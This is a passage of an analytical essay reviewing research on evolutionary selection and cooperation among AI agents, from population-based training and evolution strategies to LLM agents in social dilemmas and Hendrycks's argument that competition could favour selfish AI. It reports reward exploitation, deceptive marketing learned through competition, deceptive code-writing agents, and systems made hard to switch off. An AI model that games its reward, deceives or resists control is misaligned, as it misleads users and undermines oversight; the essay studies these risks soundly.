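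The sizes of these rewards evolved. When one agent copied another, each reward had a 5% chance of rising or falling by a fifth. The reward for picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. But evolution couldn't turn a reward into a penalty, because changing a value by a fifth never alters its sign. The designers had made eight of the 13 values positive and five negative, so agents were always rewarded for a teammate's capture.

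For each match, the computer drew one agent at random, chose three others of similar skill and split the four randomly into two teams. Matches between equals have uncertain results, so agents can learn more from them. The computer estimated skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and added the members' ratings to get a team's rating. It used these ratings to estimate how two copies of one agent would do against two copies of another. If the estimate crossed a threshold, which the paper gives as 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, rewards and settings. Under the Elo formula, an agent has a 70% chance of winning such a match if its rating is about 74 points higher than the other's.

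Selection therefore depended only on winning, and teammates always won or lost together. An agent that kept the flag to itself gained nothing unless this helped its team win, so helping a teammate was mutually beneficial rather than altruistic. Unlike the token-pushing robots, an agent couldn't gain copies by earning points for itself alone.

The teams played a zero-sum game, and the agents learned to tag opponents and to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The rivalry lasted only for a match, since an agent's opponent in one match could be its teammate in the next.

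Forty people experienced in such games played with and against the agents on unfamiliar maps. Pairs of people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then they won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, though a 5% win rate is weak evidence.

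Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, did better. On one fixed map, they learned to win consistently after six hours by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice. The agents had faster reactions and hit their targets 80% of the time, against 48% for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

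One test separated teamwork from fighting more clearly because it had no opponents. Pairs of identical agents collected flags on new maps, a task none of them had trained on.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, playing only against itself | 9 |
| Fixed rewards, in a population | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, in a population | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, in a population, with an improved network | 37 |

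The evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, although selection had favored rewards that helped agents beat opponents. Some of the improvement may come from better navigation instead of better teamwork. The task also gave agents no reason to exploit a partner, so it can't show how they would behave if they had such a reason.

### Evolved rewards in social dilemmas

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used population-based training on two games in which players are tempted to gain at the group's expense. Five players from a population of 50 took part in each game and earned a point for every apple they picked. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste builds up in a reservoir, but a player has to leave the apples to clean it and earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them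 quickly leaves fewer for everyone later.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions. In some versions it also had a small reward network, which gave it an internal reward based on how many points each of the five players had recently earned. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to maximise both game points and internal reward. Evolution adjusted the reward network and two training settings, and weaker agents also copied the policies of stronger ones. Selection depended only on game points, so an agent couldn't get copied more just by evolving a reward network that gave it large rewards.

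The researchers either chose partners at random or grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how much an agent cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its points fell below the group average. In a final version, all five players used the same reward network. The researchers selected this network by the group's total points, but still selected the policies by each agent's own points.

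| Partners | Reward network | Group score in Cleanup | Group score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Similar cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| Similar cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five | Very high | Very high |

(The paper states the two baseline scores and shows the others as graphs. A score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets if everybody picks apples as fast as possible.)

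A simple example shows why separate reward networks failed with random partners. Suppose a network makes its owner clean. The owner gives up 10 apples to do this, and the cleaning produces 20 more, shared equally by the five players. The owner gets back 4 and ends up 6 worse off, while each of the others gains 4, so selection removes that network. If all five players clean, however, each one gains 20 apples and gives up 10. Matching cooperators with each other makes this outcome more common, and a shared network gives all five players the same incentive.

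Wang and colleagues present the shared network as a form of group selection, but sharing might have been enough on its own. All five players use the same network, so ranking networks by the average player's points gives the same order as ranking them by the group's total. The level of selection therefore makes no difference, as with teams of clones.

It is more surprising that matching failed without reward networks, because agents that cleaned met others that cleaned, and copies inherited their policies. Between copying events, reinforcement learning probably undid the cooperation. An agent still earned more points by picking apples while others cleaned, and it played at least four million steps before it could take part in copying again. A reward network changed what the agent learned to do during that time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes the same problem in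 theory, where both natural selection and reinforcement learning move from cooperation to defection unless another mechanism prevents it.

The two games also produced different reward networks. In Cleanup, rewarding an agent when others earned points was enough. The Harvest network was more complicated, perhaps because it also had to discourage other agents from taking too many apples. Agents in both games could fine each other 50 points by losing 1 point themselves. In Harvest, they did this more often with separate reward networks than with a shared one. The reward networks generally worked less well when they used the points agents expected to earn instead of the points they had recently earned.

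These solutions relied on accurate information. The computer had data on how cooperative each agent had been, and the reward networks received every player's exact points. Wang and colleagues suggest testing noisy signals and deception next. But agents may not need a designer to match them. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes recent experiments in which cooperation emerged when agents learned to choose their own partners.

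### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* use a population differently. The algorithm keeps one network, makes many slightly different copies, scores them, and combines the scores into an estimate of the best direction in which to change the original. It then discards the copies and repeats the process from the changed network. The update is:

new weights = *θ* + *α* / (*nσ*) × Σ*F*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

Here *θ* is the list of current weights, *n* is the number of copies, *ε*ᵢ is the random noise for copy *i*, *σ* sets the size of that noise, *F*ᵢ is the copy's score, and *α* is the learning rate. Suppose a network has two weights, *σ* is 0.1 and *α* is 0.005. To keep the numbers simple, each noise value is +1 or −1.

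| Copy | Noise in first weight | Noise in second weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 8 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 6 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 2 |

For the first weight, the sum is 8 + 6 − 4 − 2 = 8, so the weight rises by 0.005 / 0.4 × 8 = 0.1. For the second, the sum is 8 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 4, so it rises by 0.05. The new network combines information from all four, including the worst, instead of copying A, which had the best score.

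Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that evolution strategies could train neural networks on many computers at once. With 1,440 parallel workers, the method trained a simulated human figure to walk in under ten minutes. After an hour of training on Atari games, it scored higher than the published one-day results of a standard reinforcement-learning method on 23 games and lower on 28.

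Each copy in this experiment played its own game, so it couldn't take another copy's points or obstruct it. The copies competed only for influence over the next network, which they could gain only by scoring higher. They could become direct rivals if they played in the same game, or if one could alter a file that affected another's score, as a GenProg program did.

The method also maximises the average score of the slightly different copies, not the best copy's score. It therefore favours networks that still work after small random changes, much like survival of the flattest.

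### Language models: exploits and side effects

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train language models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies of the model in each round. For years, researchers had mostly assumed that the method wouldn't work for networks with billions of weights. In Countdown, one of the tasks, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised one model's accuracy on it from 10.0% to 60.5%, while reinforcement learning got it no higher than 32.5%.

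A second task tested whether training led the model to exploit its reward. The researchers rewarded a model for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct answer, whether or not they were correct. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. The model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The model trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty.

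Qiu and colleagues suggest that an exploit is harder to find when copies of the model with slightly different weights must also score well. They offer no direct evidence for this, and the comparison covers one model and one task, with four runs per setting. An exploit that still works after small changes to the weights would not be harder to find for this reason.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, looked at how training changed abilities that were not scored during training. They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy when training on single tasks. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. The ability to follow instructions had risen by 2.2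 points with evolution strategies and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO.

Evolution strategies also changed the weights about 90 to 100 times as much. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most weights have little effect on the task, so the scores give almost no guidance about them, and each update moves them at random. The expected size of the total change is then:

√(*α*²*dT* / *N*)

Here *d* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of updates and *N* is the number of copies. With an *α* of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 updates and 30 copies, the formula gives about 87. The measured change after the first task was also about 87, and after four tasks the calculated and measured changes were both about 173.

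Nearly all of the change was therefore noise, unaffected by selection on the score. Unlike the token charge in the simulated market, random drift can damage an unscored ability that has no link to the scored one. Using four times as many copies should halve the drift but would take more computing.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolutionary strategies changed a model's weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO did, and that the model progressively lost earlier skills. The paper tracked only one earlier skill, so it doesn't show how widespread the loss was.

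Other recent work has tried to make the method faster. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a way of adding noise to large networks that takes less computation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested a variant that needs half as many evaluations for each direction it tries. In the same training time, it did better than the original in 11 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse. These comparisons measured task performance, not cooperation. The experiments by Qiu and by Hoy couldn't measure cooperation either, because each copy answered its questions alone.

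### Training partners and extortion

Research on games with mixed motives measures cooperation more directly, but some of it uses "population-based training" in another sense. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses the term to mean training one agent with many different partners. This method does not copy successful networks, and the agent and its partner share one reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

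*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) varied the partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where exploitation is rewarded. Agents that trained with a mixture of other learning agents and simple fixed strategies ended up cooperating. When an agent instead trained against a network that adapted its play during a match but never changed its weights, it learned to extort that network and took a larger share of the points. When two agents that had learned extortion this way trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

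These agents changed through reinforcement learning rather than by copying winners, so the experiment shows the effect of the partners they trained with. The pattern still resembles the earlier results on extortion strategies. A developer who trains an agent only against a fixed, accommodating partner may therefore teach it to exploit that partner, even without selection between agents.

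## Selection among language-model agents

Developers could apply selection to language-model agents at several levels. In the simulated arithmetic market, the agents' prompts evolved while the model stayed fixed. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) evolved strategies written in plain language. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies before writing its own.

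Most later studies fixed the candidates in advance and calculated which would become common. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tracked the shares of agents with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the shares of combinations of a model and an attitude. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the shares of six models, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tracked those of three prompts for a single model. None of these studies changed a model's weights.

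Selection among fixed candidates can only show which of them wins. If a model writes new strategies in every generation, new behaviour can appear, but how the model rewrites them may also affect the outcome, as it may have in the arithmetic market.

### Replicator dynamics and the Moran process

Two standard methods use a table of payoffs to predict which type will spread. Willis and Du's study provides such a table, listing the average points per round for strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 3 and mutual defection earns 1.

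| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scores | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative scores | 1.55 | 3.00 |

*Replicator dynamics* assumes a population so large that chance doesn't matter. Each type's share changes as follows:

new share = old share × type's average score / population's average score

If half of the agents are cooperative, they average 2.28 points and the aggressive ones 1.95, so the cooperative share rises to 53.8%. If only a tenth are cooperative, they average 1.70 against 1.84, and their share falls to 9.3%. The two types do equally well when 22% are cooperative. Cooperative agents take over from any higher share and disappear from any lower one. The version for continuous time is:

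ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here *x*ᵢ is type *i*'s share of the population, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, *f*ᵢ is the type's average score, and f̄ is the population's average score.

The *Moran process* describes a small population, where chance does matter. It repeats three steps:

1. Every player plays every other player and adds up its points.
2. The computer picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its points.
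3. The copy replaces a player picked completely at random.

The process ends when only one type remains. For example, in a population of three with one player of each attitude, the computer might copy the neutral player and remove the aggressive one. Aggressive players could then never reappear, because there is no mutation.

With the payoffs in the table and six players of each type, a cooperative player earns 24.3 points and an aggressive one 21.6. The next copy is therefore cooperative 53% of the time, and cooperative players eventually take over in 64% of runs. If they start with only two of the 12 places, they take over in 19% of runs, although replicator dynamics predicts they will die out.

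If all types scored the same, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is 50% in the first case and 17% in the second. This gives researchers an exact baseline for the Moran process without selection, so they don't have to run a separate control.

### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource. In each round they paired the agents, and the donor in each pair decided how much to give the recipient, which received twice that amount. Donors and recipients swapped roles in the next round. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity, but donors could see some of the recipient's past behaviour. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

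Unconditional generosity should decline under this rule, because a donor that gives away 5 units adds 10 to the total of a rival for one of the six places. If giving increases over the generations, either the agents have learned to withhold help from agents that give little, or new agents are writing more generous strategies than the ones they read.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations and had the highest average final scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash came second, and GPT-4o, whose agents grew less trusting, came last. Claude's strategies penalised free riders in increasingly elaborate ways, including by checking how a recipient's past partners had treated others. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Developers have since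 replaced all three models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Every model played the same game under the same selection rule, so the differences between models probably come from their training. But Vallinder and Hughes can't tell whether training affected the first strategies, the rewriting or both. They also told agents in the prompt to maximise their own resources and that the best half would survive, so these agents could reason about selection, unlike those in the arithmetic market. A control with randomly chosen survivors would show the effect of rewriting alone.

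### Aggressive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues avoided the rewriting problem by collecting all the strategies before selection began. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 strategies for each attitude, using three styles of prompt. The first was a direct request, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its answer, and the third described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms. ChatGPT-4o then turned every strategy into a program, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison.

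In each match of 1,000 rounds, an agent used a strategy picked at random from the set for its attitude. A copy of an agent inherited its attitude but not a particular strategy, so selection depended on how well each set did on average. Cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then played something like tit-for-tat, while aggressive ones usually opened with defection.

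Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran the Moran process 500 times for each condition. Each population of 12 started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents when the prompt asked directly for a strategy.

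| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| ChatGPT-4o (earlier study) | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier study) | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Expected without selection | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

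In Zúñiga Bolívar's runs with an equal start and no errors, aggressive agents won less often than the baseline in all 12 combinations of new model and prompt style, with win rates between 2% and 27%. Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, but this is less informative, because cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly that it hardly matters which of them wins.

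This happens because GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies defect nearly all the time and earn about 1 point per round against each other and only 1.08 against cooperative strategies, which retaliate. Cooperative strategies earn 3 against each other. When the two types start in equal numbers, a cooperative agent therefore earns more than twice as much as an aggressive one and is more than twice as likely to be copied next.

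When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive agents won 23% of runs instead of 2%, and Zúñiga Bolívar warns that the technique could make aggression more viable. But the rewriting also made the aggressive strategies much milder. The gap in cooperation rates between cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. When two aggressive agents met, each earned 2.43 points per round, up from 1.00, so a population that ended up "aggressive" would cooperate most of the time.

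Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were more worrying when the prompt described real-world situations. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.80 against cooperative ones, which earned 0.99. Aggressive agents won 24% of runs when the groups started in equal numbers and 65% when aggressive agents started in the majority.

Errors helped aggressive agents in all 12 combinations with an equal start, as expected when many of their opponents play something like tit-for-tat. When aggressive agents started in the majority and errors were included, their share of wins was usually slightly below the two-thirds baseline, so errors seem to have removed most of the cooperative agents' advantage without giving aggressive agents a large one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clearest exception, with aggressive agents winning 77% and 73% of runs under the two indirect prompt styles.

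Because these experiments have an exact baseline and no mutation, selection must account for most of the large departures from one third or two thirds. But selection could act only on the strategies the models wrote, and the models may write poor aggressive ones. Willis and colleagues found that the aggressive agents also did badly against 11 strategies written by people, though they might do better against other strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers, so the team changed the scenario to commercial engineering. A model that wrote better aggressive strategies, or was more willing to write them, could give a different result.

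The comparison between companies' models is less reliable. In the newer study each model coded its own strategies, so a difference in outcomes could reflect coding skill. Each model also produced only one set of strategies per prompt style. Repeating the Moran process 500 times reduces the effect of luck in copying, but it doesn't show how a new set of strategies would perform.

### 512 users who imitate success

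Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated a population of 512 people who choose an AI assistant and tell it whether to act selfishly or for the collective good. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games. People played in random groups of 4 or 64. Their assistants could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

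In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it. The computer doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, every player gets 2 points if at least half of the group give up 1 point each. In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows if they harvest lightly but disappears for good if they all harvest intensively at once.

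After four games of 20 rounds, each user compared scores with a random other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−(other's score − own score)))

Scores ran from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer 50% of the time, a peer ahead by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Selection was therefore fairly weak, but it continued for 2,000 generations. Users who copied a peer got a new random strategy from the matching set, because real users rarely know exactly what their assistants do.

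Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. A change from selfish to collective was as likely as the reverse, so without selection about half the users would have been collective on average. The table gives results from the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total score a group could get and 100% at the highest.

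| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated every game in groups of 64, with very poor results. Even the 23% score for collective risk is close to complete failure, since a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes would score 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 players to contribute and just miss the target. In small groups, selection clearly favoured the selfish attitude only in the collective risk game. The effect was milder in the public goods game, where the share of collective users ended below one half.

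Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because some consisted entirely of collective users and did very well. If half the population is collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that the other three members are also collective, and practically no chance of an all-collective group when there are 64 members. But random grouping alone doesn't favour unconditional helpers, so reciprocity is probably important too. Many collective strategies kept cooperating only while enough others did, so they could protect themselves against selfish players and still benefit from each other.

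Group size also changed the incentives. In a public goods group of four, a player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back. In a group of 64, the player gets back 0.03, so the net loss from contributing is nearly twice as large. Because the experiment doubles contributions at both sizes, it can't separate the effect of this larger loss from the effect of the groups' make-up. A larger multiplier for the larger groups would have kept the loss the same.

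The researchers also varied the strength of selection. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective users at both group sizes, which is good evidence that selection caused the decline. Users had asked for selfishness in their prompts, but training determined how each model responded to the request. In small groups sharing a resource, selfish and collective Gemini users together made up 84% of the population, and welfare was high because even Gemini's selfish strategies mostly preserved the resource. Stronger selection raised welfare in this game by making Gemini more common, even though it reduced the number of collective users.

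These results seem to contradict the prisoner's dilemma studies, in which aggressive agents usually lost. One likely reason is that a player with a single partner can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate, whereas in an anonymous group of 64 the same refusal also hurts 62 other players. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, used a similar imitation rule but gave agents fixed strategies that could include punishing defectors. Harsher punishment led agents to switch to cooperative strategies. The language model followed its assigned strategy in every decision, so the result probably depends more on the imitation rule and the payoffs than on the model's training.

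### Changing the rules of the game

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether different rules could make selection favour cooperation. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before acting. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

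The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to the games:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

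A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, and it can solve the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. If the partner delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 either way, so delegating is never worse than defecting. A contract can also solve the dilemma by transferring 2 points from a defector to a cooperator. Cooperating against a defector then earns 2 instead of 0, while defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3. The models had to propose such mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

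To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
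| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |

Under repetition, mediation and contracts, between 90% and 100% of outcomes were cooperative after selection. The researchers didn't simulate selection under reputation because players kept changing partners, so there was no table of payoffs for one model against another.

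Selection reduced payoffs in the original games and raised them under the three mechanisms. The models, instructions and selection rule were the same in every condition, so the difference must come from the rules of the games. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism. This left it open to exploitation, and selection removed it, which reduced cooperation. GPT-4o also had the lowest score after selection under mediation and contracts, where it sometimes recognised the best action but chose at random to remain unpredictable. Its decline under those two mechanisms probably increased cooperation.

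Reputation worked surprisingly badly, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used similar information successfully in the donor game. Players cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Showing them more history also reduced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under a version of reputation with enough information, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, so which one a population reaches depends on how the agents behave.

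The experiment doesn't show how cooperation would hold up against new models. It had only six candidates and no mutation, so cooperation was never tested against an agent that specialised in exploiting badly designed contracts. It also repeated each match-up just three times, and 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics can turn a small measured difference into a complete takeover. The mediators and contracts worked perfectly, whereas real agreements need someone to enforce them.

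### Agents that read each other's code

The experiments so far gave agents few ways to mislead each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used *open-source games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code before choosing its moves. Players could therefore write programs that cooperated only with opponents whose code looked cooperative, or that included code designed to look harmless.

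All the agents used the same model, Kimi-K2, with one of three prompts. Payoff-maximising agents tried to get the highest score, cooperative agents did the same without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and deceptive agents could mislead opponents if it helped. Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program. The researchers repeated this in ten independent runs and used the average payoffs for replicator dynamics.

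The experiments used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Leaving the opponent's coins alone therefore counts as cooperation.

In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents eliminated both other types, whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. Neither type could invade an established population of the other, so the winner depended on the starting mix.

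Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Coin Game because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to program. A Coin Game program also has to navigate a grid and infer what the opponent is doing. Reciprocity was similarly hard for the food-collecting robots, which had to evolve it as physical behaviour. Language models' training data also contains a lot about tit-for-tat, so their success with it may not carry over to less familiar games.

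Since all agents used the same model, consistent differences between the types must come from their prompts. Chance could still have influenced the averages. A useful control would have been to split agents with the same prompt into three groups and compare the groups as if they were different types. If replicator dynamics also produced a clear winner among these identical agents, ten runs would be too few.

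Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they generally didn't score much more than those opponents. This suggests that telling a model to deceive doesn't make it good at deception. Reading the deceptive agents' code may also have helped other agents defend themselves. Cooperative agents often responded to an opponent's previous program with specific countermeasures.

### Competition without copying

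In some experiments, agents respond to success or scarcity but are not copied. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that fished in a common lake. Nobody told the agents how their actions would affect their payoffs. They could read about the results of more successful peers, and propose and vote on a shared rule.

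The researchers removed each feature in turn and measured how many rounds passed before the fish ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50. Groups with neither feature lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from successful peers but not vote lasted 17.6, and groups that could vote but not learn from peers lasted 27.1. Learning from successful peers helped in some conditions, but it was a poor substitute for an agreed rule, perhaps because agents imitated peers who were doing well in the short term by overfishing.

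Gupta and colleagues also found that, where fish were plentiful, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while altruistic or selfish starting instructions explained only 2%. Training may therefore matter more than a short starting instruction, at least in this game. The agents never copied a strategy directly, so these figures don't measure the effect of selection.

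Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how much food agents needed to survive. Agents completed 11 or 12 trades when survival was easy, 29 when food was moderately scarce and 8 when it was very scarce. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation. But the game with 8 trades lasted only 20 turns instead of 60, so its rate of 0.40 trades per turn was not far below the 0.48 at moderate scarcity. Agents made no trades in the harshest game, but it lasted only five turns. Most settings had only one run, and agents inherited nothing from earlier games.

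Two other studies give more reason for concern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences. In their sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. Ying and colleagues (2026) report deception among agents competing in a bidding arena. Neither study involves classical population selection. El and Zou updated the model's weights through training, so their result concerns what a model learns from competition.

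The sales result resembles the loss of accuracy in the arithmetic market. Buyers rewarded persuasive messages, and the messages became less honest because honesty wasn't rewarded. Most of the game experiments exclude this danger because a computer records every move and calculates the payoffs, so an agent that defects can't persuade the scorer that it cooperated. These experiments are therefore better evidence about free riding than about lying, which benefits an agent most when others can't check what it has done.

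## Whether the results carry over to AI development

In most of these experiments, a researcher wrote the scoring rule and a computer did the copying. Commercial AI systems spread for more varied reasons. Developers decide which versions to build on, customers decide which to pay for, and rivals imitate whatever sells. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to natural selection and whether it would make AI systems ruthless.

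### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins with the three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread), which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individual users adapt them to different jobs. They resemble their predecessors because developers modify old systems, reuse the data and training methods that worked, and imitate competitors. Some also sell better than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users because it became slow and failed to display many websites, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

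These conditions are so easy to meet that they are little help in predicting the outcome. The plans for the cleaning robot met all three and produced clean rooms. Browsers also met them, and became faster and more secure. The argument therefore depends on which traits help an AI system to spread.

Hendrycks's next premise is that competition will weaken human direction. He imagines a company that checks its AI system's work carefully at first. After months without finding anything to correct, it stops, because checking is slow. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse fall behind. Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. If commanders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but face certain defeat without them, they may accept the risk.

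He also cites the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later by playing against itself, was much stronger, but its decisions were much harder to explain. This loss of transparency is reasonable evidence that competition can erode a trait that nobody scores, as the charge for tokens eroded accuracy in the arithmetic market. It is weaker evidence that people will lose control of copying, since AlphaZero's developers could still decide whether to run it.

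The last premise is that selection will favour selfish traits. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second may make more money. An agent that only seems useful can attract as many customers as one that is useful. And a company is more likely to keep an agent that its daily operations depend on than one that is easy to switch off.

However, Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. The word covers an AI system that helps other AI systems but not people, and one that does a job so well that a person loses theirs. On that definition, a cheap, honest and obedient program can be selfish. Evidence that AI systems are replacing workers would therefore support his conclusion without showing whether they deceive anyone or resist control.

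He thinks selection is certain to occur in some form, but that its intensity is an open question. The intensity depends on how quickly AI systems change, how many different ones there are, and how hard their owners compete.

### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature could protect people, and mostly concludes that they could not.

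Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. An AI system about as capable as a person might gain from trading favours with people, but a far more capable one might gain almost nothing. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. In the earlier models, the benefit *b* that a person can return falls until helping them isn't worthwhile, however likely the two are to meet again. AI systems could still return favours to each other.

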